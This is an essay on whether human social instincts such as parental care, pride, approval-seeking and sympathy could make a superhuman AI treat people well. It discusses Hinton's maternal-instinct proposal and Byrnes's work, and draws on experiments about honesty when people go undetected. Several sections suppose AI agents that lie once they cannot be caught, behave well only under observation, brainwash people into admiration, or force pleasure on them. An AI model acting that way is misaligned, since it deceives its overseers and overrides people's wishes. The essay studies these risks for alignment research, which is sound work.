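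People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, about ten for every human alive. The Sentience Institute, which studies how moral concern expands, estimates that about 99 percent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms. In its 2017 survey, 58 percent of American adults said that most farmed animals were treated well, and 75 percent said that they usually bought products from animals treated humanely. If the estimate is even roughly right, many of these answers must be wrong, and they look like the fifth failure on a national scale.

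People seem to see less of a mind in animals partly because it suits them. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) asked meat-eaters to rate the mental abilities of a cow or a sheep. Participants gave ratings about 0.4 standard deviations lower when told that the animal would be killed for food. Jacobs and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with roughly 1,000 people and found a difference of 0.3. The effect is real but modest, and most people who eat cows don't convince themselves that cows are mindless.

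Slavery is an even more troubling case, because its victims triggered every detector that humans have. European and American traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic, and around 1.8 million of them died on the way. In 1860 the United States held nearly four million people in slavery. Enslavers lived alongside them, talked to them and often had children with them. Several southern states banned teaching enslaved people to read, which would have made no sense if lawmakers had thought they had no minds. Enslavers did all this with ordinary human social instincts, although many societies later came to see slavery as an outrage.

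Dogs and pigs are about equally unlike us, and both have faces and cry when hurt. People usually treat dogs better, and the clearest reason is that they gain much more from killing pigs. Across all these cases, how well the powerful treat the weak seems to depend heavily on how much they would have to give up to be kind. A superhuman agent might have to give up very little, since keeping eight billion people comfortable might take a tiny share of its resources. But it might also want the land, energy or materials that people were using, and then it would gain from treating us badly, as people gain from killing pigs.

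### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, thinks a mother's relationship with her baby offers a better precedent. In August 2025, he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and get more control, and so thinks attempts to dominate it will fail. He said that we know of just one case in which the smarter party is controlled by the less smart one, which is a mother and her baby. He added that most superintelligent AIs with this instinct would choose to keep it because they would not want people to die.

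Hinton has repeated the idea throughout 2026. He said that you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in Boran (2026), *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). At a conference in Toronto, he said that AIs must care more about us than about themselves, and that only such AIs could protect us from rogue ones (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). He called this the best he could do so far. In September he said that the main concern of today's AIs is achieving whatever goal people give them, not our well-being (Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

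Hinton has described what he wants but hasn't offered a way to build it. Balogh (2026) reports in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* that Hinton answered "Not really" when asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun. Byrnes's research on social drives is one attempt to find such a method, though it began years before Hinton's speech and doesn't focus on mothers.

"Controlled" is also too strong a word. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets. Hinton doesn't need a claim that strong, however. If an AI that made all the important decisions still badly wanted people to live and flourish, his main fear would not come true.

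### What parental care responds to

The biology supports part of Hinton's argument, because parental care is a motivation that engineers might isolate. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid or ignore pups. In 1972 Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt transfused blood from new mothers into such females, and they began caring for pups within about 15 hours. Besides hormones, contact with pups can trigger this care. Rosenblatt had already found that rats without offspring, including males, often became parental after about a week of living with pups.

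Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues (2014) also found some of the cells involved in mice. The cells are in the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus where Byrnes guesses that the person flag may be. Destroying them badly impaired parental care in both sexes. Activating them in virgin males, which normally attack pups, led the males to groom the pups instead.

The same animal can therefore switch between killing infants and caring for them. In nature, the switch depends on conditions that once made care worthwhile. A ewe learns the smell of her newborn lamb within a few hours and then butts strange lambs away. Giant pandas often have twins, but in the wild a mother usually raises only one. Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard (2019) found reports of females killing other females' young in about 30 percent of 289 mammal species. This was more common where females bred in groups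 and might compete for food or space.

Even a devoted mother's interests differ from her child's. Trivers worked out why in 1974, using Hamilton's idea of relatedness. Suppose that more milk would give this baby a benefit *b* but cost its future full siblings *c*. The mother is equally related to all her children, so natural selection favours her giving the milk only when

*b > c*

The baby is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so selection favours its demanding the milk whenever

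*b > c/2*

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 15, the baby will demand milk that the mother is better off refusing. An AI mother would have eight billion children with conflicting interests, and maternal instinct by itself doesn't settle whose interests should come first. The essay *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI*, by a parent who finds some hope in loving their children more than themselves, leaves this problem open.

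People and AIs share no genes, but this matters less than it may seem, because parental drives respond to cues that can also come from someone else's child. Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007) compared about 13,000 American households and found that two adoptive parents gave children at least as much time, money and attention as two biological parents did. Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) found a higher risk of maltreatment in Dutch families with stepparents, but not in adoptive families. These studies show that kinship isn't necessary for parental care, but not that anyone would do as well, since adoptive parents choose to have a child and go through screening first.

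Reliance on cues also makes parents easy to exploit. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, partly because the chick's rapid begging calls sound like a whole nest of young warblers. An AI with maternal drives could be exploited in the same way. Another AI might imitate human cues of helplessness, display them more strongly than humans do, and receive the care that Hinton intended for us.

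### Objections to the mother model

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. As Boran presents the argument, machines can at best simulate caring, and simulated caring does not guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change.

A defender of Hinton could answer that hormones matter here mostly through their effect on circuits. They make pups attractive instead of repellent, and a programmer can write a reward function that changes in the same way without any hormones. Thagard's argument is stronger against a chatbot that has only learned to write like a loving parent than against a brain-like AGI that finds human suffering directly punishing, because that AGI's incentives would include care. But nobody has built such an AGI, and even real sympathy leaves an incentive to look away from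 suffering, so Thagard's worry about incentives still applies in another form.

Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, raises doubts about whether maternal instinct exists. Boran calls the concept culturally loaded and says that Hinton's metaphor treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. This is a fair criticism of the name, since fathers and adoptive parents can care for children just as devotedly, and human mothers differ greatly in how they feel about their babies. But Hinton could call the drive parental without changing his proposal, which depends only on the fact that some creatures strongly want to protect weaker ones.

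Boran also argues that we need governance and accountability. Hinton would probably agree, since he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. If somebody builds it anyway, its wishes will matter a great deal.

Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that maternal instinct was "the wrong way to frame it", ABC 17 News reports. She wants human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection applies strongly to any plan that would treat adults as permanent babies. Parents normally expect their children to grow up and run their own lives, but humans might never catch up with a superintelligent mother. But a call to preserve human agency doesn't explain why an AI that could easily ignore us would choose to respect it, a question Hinton is at least trying to answer.

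Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he called the proposal a simplified version of his own plan, in which an AI can pursue only the objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails. These would include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as "Don't run people over". LeCun compared the guardrails to the instincts evolution gave animals, and noted that parental drives extend to helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones we might otherwise eat.

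That spillover might lead a superhuman agent to care for humans as people care for cute animals, but it is unreliable, as the figures on farmed animals show. LeCun's guardrails don't avoid the moral-circle problem, because a rule against running people over works only if the system correctly recognises people.

In *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a mother of two objects to the ideal itself. In her experience, the instinct is powerful but fades, and on some nights exhaustion replaces it completely. In animals it may last only weeks or months. When it lasts too long in humans, she says, it can turn into domination disguised as concern. One commenter replied that engineers could give an AI the care without the tiredness and other desires that compete with it. This is a good answer to the problem of exhaustion, but removing the competing desires might make the domination worse.

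The same commenter doubted that mothers always care about what their babies want. A mother may like to hold her baby because *she* enjoys it. Another commenter thought the best real example of Hinton's model was the housecat, which gets a much more intelligent species to feed it partly by exploiting maternal instincts. Karen McComb and colleagues (2009) found some support for this. Cats that want food can add a high-pitched sound, similar to a baby's cry, to their purr, and people find these purrs more urgent. But cats didn't choose how much control humans would have over them, and most owners neuter their cats.

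### Would a caring AI keep caring?

Hinton claims that a caring AI would want to keep its instinct. An AI that wants people to live, and can see that deleting this desire would lead it to let them die, has a reason to keep the desire. For similar reasons, a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed their love. Hinton said only that *most* such AIs would refuse to give up the instinct, and by October 2026 he seemed less certain. At a festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which cites the news agency EFE.

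Byrnes's five failures show that an AI could also stop helping people without deleting its maternal drive. A parent who would never take the pill may still turn off the baby monitor to get some sleep. An AI could keep the drive and gradually spend less time observing people who were difficult to help, without ever having to decide that it no longer cared.

Balogh, a health-data researcher in Hungary, built a very small test of how care might persist. In his simulated world, people become thirsty, and a "child" network can bring them water, replace poisoned water or work on its own task. A "mother" network first trains it to score each action by how it affects other people. Harmless actions get 1, letting someone's request expire gets 0.2, and poisoning someone gets 0. Whenever at least one action scores 0.5 or more, the child may choose only among those. Its own reward decides only which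 permitted action it takes, so even an enormous reward for its own task doesn't allow it to leave someone thirsty.

Once the mother had gone, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. In a second world, where the child prepared something to say to someone, the networks completed 270 episodes without a harmful word. When an action affects several people, the system uses the action's lowest score for any of them. This gives a definite answer to the problem of many children, though people might choose a different one.

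Balogh also worked out how much bad teaching the scores can withstand. Suppose that a fraction *f* of what the child later learns comes from sources that call every action perfectly acceptable. The score for ignoring a thirsty person then drifts towards

*0.2(1 − f) + f = 0.2 + 0.8f*

This reaches the threshold of 0.5 when *f* is 3/8, so the child avoids this error as long as fewer than 37.5 percent of its later lessons are of that kind. The result covers one version of the fifth failure, in which other sources persuade the agent that everyone is fine.

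The design depends on protections that the child cannot remove, and Balogh says he has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them. The design also starts with the moral-circle problem solved. The scoring part of the network receives a fixed description of who needs help, how much time is left and whether the water is safe, so the child never has to work out from a face, a voice or a bank record that somebody is thirsty.

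## Would it behave well when nobody could catch or shame it?

In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, argues that anybody with such a ring would do much the same, because people behave justly only when they have to. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 117* connects his argument with recent experiments on why people follow rules.

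A superhuman agent might have something like the ring permanently. It could delete records, forge evidence and predict which lies people would believe, and anyone who found out might have no way to punish it. Byrnes traces honesty and norm-following to Approval Reward, which depends on how other people seem to feel about us. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he went back and forth for a long time on whether the good effects of Approval Reward would survive extreme differences in power. He presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

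### The pessimist's case

The pessimist's argument starts with the human desire for prestige. Some writers in Byrnes's circles think that people mostly do whatever will bring them the most prestige, and hide this from themselves because self-deception helps. Byrnes thinks this theory explains less than its supporters believe, but he accepts that the desire is real and sometimes very strong.

People who want admiration usually have to do something admirable, or at least appear to. A superhuman agent could instead brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adoration than any human can now. A dislike of flattery can lead a king to look for sincere advisers, but it wouldn't protect people from this agent, because its brainwashed admirers would be sincere.

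The pessimist's other example is honesty. Byrnes considers himself unusually scrupulous about it, and when he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. The pessimist argues that he imagines this only because it could happen. A powerful enough agent could think of lies so safe that it couldn't even conceive of being caught, and then nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, Approval Reward produces some cooperation among people with similar amounts of power, because they can catch and shame each other, but it can't make a superhuman agent treat humans well.

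### Acting for someone who isn't there

The optimist replies that Approval Reward produces two kinds of desire. A consequentialist desire is about how the future turns out, such as wanting people to admire you next year. A virtue-based desire is about acting as a certain kind of agent now, such as an honest one. The optimist accepts that consequentialist desires are dangerous but thinks pride often produces virtue-based ones.

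Some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. The ones who choose a cartoon character don't plot to brainwash it into liking them, because it doesn't exist. The pessimist points out that a few people write stories in which their fictional hero compliments them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

Byrnes explains how this could work in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). In his example, Alex is proud of being honest because he admires Hugh, and Hugh prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he was honest. If the trick worked, Hugh would be pleased later. But Alex has to decide now, and when he considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad.

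The same mechanism could stop an agent from altering people's brains to make them admire it. The altered people would approve of what it had done, but an agent that judged its plans by imagining how present-day people would react would dislike this plan, because they would not approve. Byrnes is borrowing from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who hoped to build "approval-directed agents" that do only what their supervisors would want them to do. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods would work, but he thinks human pride shows that such a motive can exist in an intelligent mind. He admits that Alex might still trick Hugh if some other desire outweighed Alex's pride.

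A commenter on that post objected that nothing corrects an imagined judge. The real Hugh can tell Alex he has misunderstood what honesty requires, but a cartoon character can't. The commenter also couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. Byrnes answered that he doesn't care how common the motive is. If a few people sometimes act this way, brains can do it, and engineers might learn how. He believes some people stick to their principles when they are confident nobody will ever know, or even when they expect the people they love most to despise them for it.

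This is a good answer to the claim that such people are rare, but it doesn't solve the problem of correction. Imagined approval feels good, so an agent has a reason to imagine a lenient judge. After enough time without the real Hugh, the Hugh that Alex imagines might agree with him about nearly everything.

The pessimist also argues that pride may work for a while, but perhaps needs occasional real experiences of winning approval or being caught. Byrnes compares the short run to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where you may feel anxious even though you know the spider can't get out. Similarly, a lie can still feel bad after you're sure nobody will discover it, because it resembles earlier lies that people did discover. But a learned reaction that keeps turning out to be wrong may eventually fade.

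The optimist suggests that engineers could find whatever makes this grounding necessary and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this because continued learning poses a dilemma. If an agent keeps updating its sense of right and wrong from new signals, new technologies may create situations where those signals no longer mean what its designers intended. If it stops updating, its old reactions may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both options unpleasant, but notes that humanity would face the same dilemma even if AGI were impossible.

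### Why fear of being caught is not niceness

The optimist then asks Byrnes to look more closely at his own honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him if he is confident he's right, even when he knows it will annoy them and make them think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, we would expect the opposite. Byrnes concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that he fears failing at this, especially in public but also in private.

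A simple rule, with invented numbers, shows why the difference matters. Suppose an agent lies whenever

*gain > p × shame + pride*

Here *p* is the agent's estimate of its chance of being caught, and "pride" is how bad it would feel about lying even if nobody ever knew. Let the gain be 3 and the shame be 100.

| Chance of being caught | Expected shame | Agent with no pride | Agent with pride of 5 |
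|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| 1% | 1 | Lies | Tells the truth |
| 0 | 0 | Lies | Tells the truth |

The two agents behave identically while people can watch them closely, so testers might trust both. Making the first one more cautious would only make it wait longer. As the optimist says, a ruthless agent that is afraid of being caught will hold off until it has a very good plan. Pride wouldn't always stop the second agent from lying either. If the gain rose to 8, it would lie once it was sure of getting away with it, and a superhuman agent could gain a great deal from some lies.

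Ordinary training could easily produce an agent that misbehaves when it can avoid being caught. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want her to *notice* it following the rules, and would be ready to deceive her. Approval Reward works differently because it responds to the agent's thoughts, including thoughts about what an absent friend would say, and the agent can't easily hide those thoughts from the reward function.

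Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in a certain kind of setup, so designers can't expect them to appear automatically. This seems reasonable given his argument, though most of his evidence is introspection. Experiments can at least test whether people behave well when they believe nobody can catch them.

### Lies that nobody can detect

In one common experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and gets more money for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether any particular person lied. But if a large group reports far too many sixes, some of its members must have lied.

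*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On its scale, a group that told the truth would score 0 and one that always claimed the largest payment would score 1. The average was 0.234, whereas Glaucon would presumably have predicted a score near 1. People therefore gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

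The stakes, which ranged from a few cents to $50, made almost no difference. Some participants reported up to 50 times, and repetition was associated with slightly more honest reports. This is evidence against the idea that people quickly stop being honest once they learn they can get away with lying.

Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with students in Nottingham and Oxford to find out why people were honest. Each student privately drew one of 50 chips from an envelope and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. Nobody could check the report. In one version 5 of the chips were worth £10, and in the other 30 were. Of the students who drew £4, an estimated 39 percent claimed £10 when £10 chips were rare, compared with 67 percent when they were common. Students seem to have lied more when £10 chips were common because the lie was easier to believe.

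In another of the experiments, students drew numbered chips either in private or with a computer recording the draw. They exaggerated less when there was a record, even though the experimenters could not match it to a name.

These results fit neither of Byrnes's characters. How believable a lie was shouldn't matter to people who cared only about *being* honest, and people who cared only about *seeming* honest should have converged on the same report, which they never did in the 90 studies. Abeler and colleagues tested many possible explanations, and the only two that fitted all the evidence combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. Both pride and shame would then be greater than zero in the rule above.

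A superhuman agent could make nearly all its lies believable, so the 67 percent is probably a better guide to its temptations than the 39 percent. The other third of those students still told the truth, which cost them £6 each.

Other evidence is less clear about the effect of larger rewards. *The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, reports that dishonesty did depend on the size of the reward and on whether the lie affected other people. It was also more common in laboratories than in field studies. One large field study is fairly encouraging. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner for 40 percent of the wallets with no money and 51 percent of those with about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tested wallets with about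 $94, the rate was 72 percent. Keeping more money may feel more like theft, which would fit the optimist's account of self-image. But an employee who kept a wallet couldn't be sure its owner would never come looking for it.

### Giving in private

Generosity seems to depend more on being seen than honesty does. In the dictator game, one participant receives money and decides how much, if any, to give a stranger. Abeler and colleagues cite an average gift of 28 percent. But in most versions the experimenters can see what each person gives.

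Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) designed a double-blind version, in which even the experimenters couldn't find out who had given what. About two-thirds of the participants gave nothing. This became well-known evidence that people are generous mainly for show. But Gary Bolton and colleagues (1998) and Franziska Barmettler and colleagues (2012) found no such effect of anonymity. Hoffman's elaborate procedure may have made participants think that keeping the money was normal, so it is unclear how much the secrecy itself mattered.

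Jason Dana and colleagues (2006) found a clearer sign that people care what the recipient thinks. Participants could leave a $10 dictator game with $9, and the recipient would then never learn about the game. About a third took the $9, though they could have stayed and kept all $10. When the recipient wouldn't learn about the game either way, almost nobody paid to leave. Some people evidently give because they don't want to disappoint someone who expects a gift, and will pay to avoid creating that expectation.

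People may also give because they know they are in an experiment. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) had strangers at Las Vegas bus stops given casino chips they could share with someone nearby. None of those who didn't know about the experiment shared any.

If Approval Reward responds to imagined observers, even a picture of eyes might improve behaviour. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2006) put pictures above an honesty box in a university coffee room, and people paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when the picture showed eyes as when it showed flowers. The study covered only one room for ten weeks. Two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) found that such pictures didn't make people more generous. Keith Dear and colleagues (2019) combined 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour, such as littering, and found about 35 percent less of it when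 eyes were displayed. So the pictures probably do little for generosity, but they may discourage some bad behaviour. The people in the coffee room knew that the pictures couldn't see them, so a superhuman agent might also respond to such pictures despite knowing this.

### Obeying a pointless rule

Lies and selfish choices can hurt somebody, so experiments on them can't separate respect for a norm from concern for the people hurt when someone breaks it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested whether people follow a rule when breaking it hurts nobody and nobody enforces it. Online participants moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, while their payment fell every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for the green light. Waiting cost people about half their money.

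Even so, 70 percent waited. The share was 58 percent among participants who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them. Many of these people worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where whoever posts a task can refuse to pay for it, so some may have obeyed to make sure they were paid. But students in a laboratory in Nottingham obeyed at about the same rate, 60 percent.

Gächter and colleagues then asked new participants what they would do if different numbers of people followed the rule. About 20 percent would follow it regardless, 34 percent would break it regardless, and 31 percent would follow it only if enough others did. The rest gave less consistent answers. Results were similar when the question instead varied how many people disapproved of breaking the rule. So although most people obeyed in private, only about a fifth would do so regardless of what others did or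 thought.

A small risk of punishment made little difference. In a later experiment, 55 percent of participants followed the basic rule, and 61 percent did so when breaking it would cancel a $1 donation to the Red Cross. When the researchers added a 10 percent chance that rule-breakers would lose all their money, the figure was 62 percent. It reached 78 percent only when the chance was 90 percent. This counts somewhat against the pessimist's view that a faint chance of getting caught is the main reason people behave well. But losing a small payment to a computer program is very different from having a friend discover that you lied.

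An engineer who copied a typical person's social instincts might therefore get an agent that behaves like any of these groups. Even the group that sounds most promising, the fifth who obey unconditionally, may follow a harmful rule, since they will follow a pointless one whatever anyone thinks.

### Whose approval would count?

For people who do care about others' opinions, it matters whose opinions they are. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that birds have preferences, but nobody cares whether a bird approves of their lunch or their choice of partner. A superhuman agent might likewise disregard human approval and care only what other AIs thought of it. Another commenter worried that copies of an AI might seek approval from their own group, whose values could then drift away from ours.

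This objection weakens the optimist's case as well as the pessimist's. An agent that didn't respect people would have no reason to brainwash them into admiring it, but it also wouldn't feel ashamed when it imagined their disapproval. Imagining Hugh's disapproval restrains Alex only because Alex admires Hugh.

Byrnes says that answering this question requires a much more detailed design, because programmers could adjust many settings that have no equivalent in the brain. In the *Notes*, he suggests that they could use ordinary video-recognition software to choose whose approval the AGI wants. Parents have no such control when their teenagers come to admire terrible people. Such control might give the agent the right idols at first, but it is harder to predict whether the agent would still admire them after surpassing them in every skill, particularly if approval matters less when little is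 at stake.

People can want someone's approval without depending on them. They try to live up to dead parents, who can no longer help or punish them, and a grown scientist may still want to impress a schoolteacher she surpassed long ago. But these attachments usually began when the other person was older, more capable or more powerful. An agent that thought faster than people from the start might never have a period of looking up to them unless its designers arranged one.

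In an experiment reported in *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026) varied the political side of the person who set a rule. Between 52.3 and 57.8 percent of participants complied, with no meaningful difference between the two sides, though people who felt more emotionally distant from the rule-setter complied less. Compliance can evidently survive a good deal of dislike, at least between humans. But political opponents still see each other as people whose opinions might matter, and most of us don't see birds that way.

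### What happens when nobody ever corrects you?

The pessimist says that people "go off the rails" without social contact. Some evidence supports this, but most of it concerns distress and aggression more than conscience. Moriel Zelikowsky and colleagues (2018) found that two weeks of isolation made mice more aggressive. David Lovell and colleagues (2007) found that prisoners whom Washington State released directly from high-security isolation committed new felonies at a higher rate than similar prisoners who had not been isolated. But prisons don't choose people for isolation at random, and solitary confinement is a harsh punishment as well as a lack of company.

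Christopher Knight lived alone in the woods of Maine from 1986 to 2013, spoke to almost nobody, and survived by burgling nearby cabins about 1,000 times. He later told the journalist Michael Finkel that he knew each time that it was wrong and was ashamed of it. If his account is accurate, his conscience lasted for 27 years with almost no social contact but didn't stop him from stealing. He also risked arrest the whole time, and police eventually caught him in a trap.

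A superhuman agent needn't be lonely. Byrnes thinks the brain circuits behind loneliness are separate from those behind compassion and approval, and he sees no use for loneliness in an AGI. The agent would also have billions of people to talk to, but there might be nobody who could show it that it had done wrong and make it care.

No human experiment has tested for long how people behave when nobody can catch or shame them. Participants in the die-rolling studies got away with a few small lies, but their friends and employers could still catch them in others. Years of real praise and blame had also formed their consciences. Suppose, for illustration, that every undetected lie made the next one feel 0.1 percent less bad. After 50 lies, about 95 percent of the original aversion would remain (0.999^50), and an experiment would probably miss the change. After 5,000 lies, less than 1 percent would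 remain. A very fast agent that dealt with millions of people could have that many opportunities to lie in a day.

The aversion might also last indefinitely. Someone who avoids every spider never learns that most are harmless, and can stay afraid for life. Likewise, an agent that never lied would never experience lying safely, so whether its aversion lasted could depend largely on whether it ever started lying.

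### A learner whose caregiver leaves for good

A computer simulation can remove the source of approval permanently. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated a learner that moves around a grid of 25 squares. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches a green square. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon becomes good at reaching the green square. But when the caregiver leaves, the learner still loses points for each step and can no longer earn any, so it quickly stops going there.

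Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner a second neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, this network supplied the rewards, so the learner had something like Alex's imagined Hugh. The learner did as well as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training on grids with one obstacle, it also learned to handle grids with five, and its results were not significantly different from those of a learner that still received real rewards.

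The researchers then tried a helping task, in which a boulder blocked another character's path to its goal and only the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other character got through. Once the caregiver was gone, the ordinary learner stopped helping, while the learner with internal rewards kept clearing the path in grids it had not seen.

This shows that helpful behaviour can outlast the approval that taught it, at least in a very simple world. But the learner could save only a few steps by refusing to help, and it couldn't deceive the caregiver or edit its own reward network.

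The method failed when the second network had too little experience of the caregiver. In the original task of reaching the green square, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained that network on one-twelfth of the usual data and then removed the caregiver. As the learner practised, its internal rewards rose but it reached the green square less often, because it had found that walking in certain loops earned points from the faulty network. With the caregiver gone, nothing corrected the mistake. This is the problem with imagined judges that the commenter raised with Byrnes, and a more capable agent would probably be better at finding such mistakes to exploit.

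The network's error fell about tenfold each time the number of rewards doubled. But more praise helps only if the learner can tell what the praise is for. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a human caregiver would naturally praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, because the learner's part of the job is then over. A simple learner would conclude that the goal was to move boulders, whether or not anyone needed to get past.

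## Could strong compassion lead it to force happiness on people?

An agent with very strong compassion could be dangerous. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that Sympathy Reward roughly produces a desire for people, and perhaps animals, to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. This desire is consequentialist, so it favours any action that would achieve this, including actions people would hate.

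Someone who wants others to be happy might cook a sad friend a meal. A superhuman agent with the same desire could strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips, which is Byrnes's example. Or it might kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium, hypothetical matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. The agent's moral circle would affect which it preferred. If it felt sympathy only for humans, it would have to keep us alive to keep us happy, but if it felt sympathy for anything capable of pleasure, it might regard humans as an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

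Byrnes grants that this is not the worst possible future, but he thinks the vast majority of people would want a better one. He would like people to be able to live normal lives or become something radically different, whichever they want.

Seeing how frightened people were might not stop a compassionate agent, because it would weigh their fear against the pleasure they would feel later. Suppose, with invented numbers on the earlier scale from −1 to +1, that a woman normally feels +0.2. She would feel −1 for the hour it took to drag her to the table, and +1 from then on. That hour is 1.2 points worse than her normal life, and each later hour is 0.8 points better, so the pleasure would make up for the fear in an hour and a half. The agent could also prevent the fear by putting her to sleep first.

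An obvious fix is to have the agent care about what people want instead of how they feel. But Byrnes doesn't know how to give a brain-like AGI a goal as complicated as what people would want if they knew more. Caring about people's feelings is one of the few goals he has ideas for how to instill.

### What holds ordinary people back

Byrnes thinks ordinary people feel a weak version of the same temptation. According to *Social drives 1*, sympathy gives us some motivation to rescue people from struggles they find meaningful, or to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. We mostly don't want to do these things, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward. It is unpleasant to imagine how furious the unhappy person would be to find out, and people also come to take pride in respecting each other's wishes.

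Christiano remarked that if normal people were trying to help some creatures who really disliked it, the people would try another way. Byrnes agrees, and in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* he traces this intuition to Approval Reward as well. An agent with only sympathy might instead hide what it was doing, or alter the creatures so that they no longer minded.

People also have a more practical reason to leave others alone. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that the strongest argument against the public interfering in people's private conduct is that it will probably interfere wrongly. If people hold back mainly because they have learned this, we should expect less restraint from a superhuman agent, which might predict what would make us happy much better than we can. Byrnes's explanation is more hopeful, because an agent could take pride in respecting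 others' wishes even if it were good at running their lives.

### Would people want the happiness anyway?

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked a version of this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone inside would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have good reasons to refuse to plug in, because we want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have those experiences.

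Most people do say they would refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 percent of participants refused in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, and 71 percent in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, which used a shorter description. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seemed to reject the terms of the story, for instance because they worried that the machine would malfunction. Others cited responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told readers to set these aside.

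These complications matter much less here than they do to philosophers asking whether anything besides pleasure makes a life go well. A person who stays out of the machine to look after her children has still refused, and an agent that put her in would be overriding her decision.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010 by asking students whether they would leave if they learned that they were already in a machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives, 50 percent when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13 percent when they were really in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13 percent figure without mentioning the prison, which makes people seem much more attached to the machine than they were.

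Many more people would stay in an experience machine than would enter one. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests this may be partly because people prefer the status quo and dislike risk. Basil Smith offered a more flattering explanation, that people may want to keep their existing relationships, and *Experience machine experiments* set out to investigate it. De Brigard's samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

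Whichever explanation is right, asking people afterwards would be a poor safeguard. An agent could put everyone into machines by force, tell them later what it had done, and find that about half preferred to stay.

People may also be fairly willing to choose an experience machine for somebody else. Weijers asked participants to choose for a stranger who had already spent half of their life in a machine and had most of their enjoyable experiences there. Fifty-five percent chose the machine. This suggests that ordinary human attitudes wouldn't reliably lead an agent to take people out. It doesn't prove that people care less about reality when the life isn't their own, because the stranger was also used to the machine.

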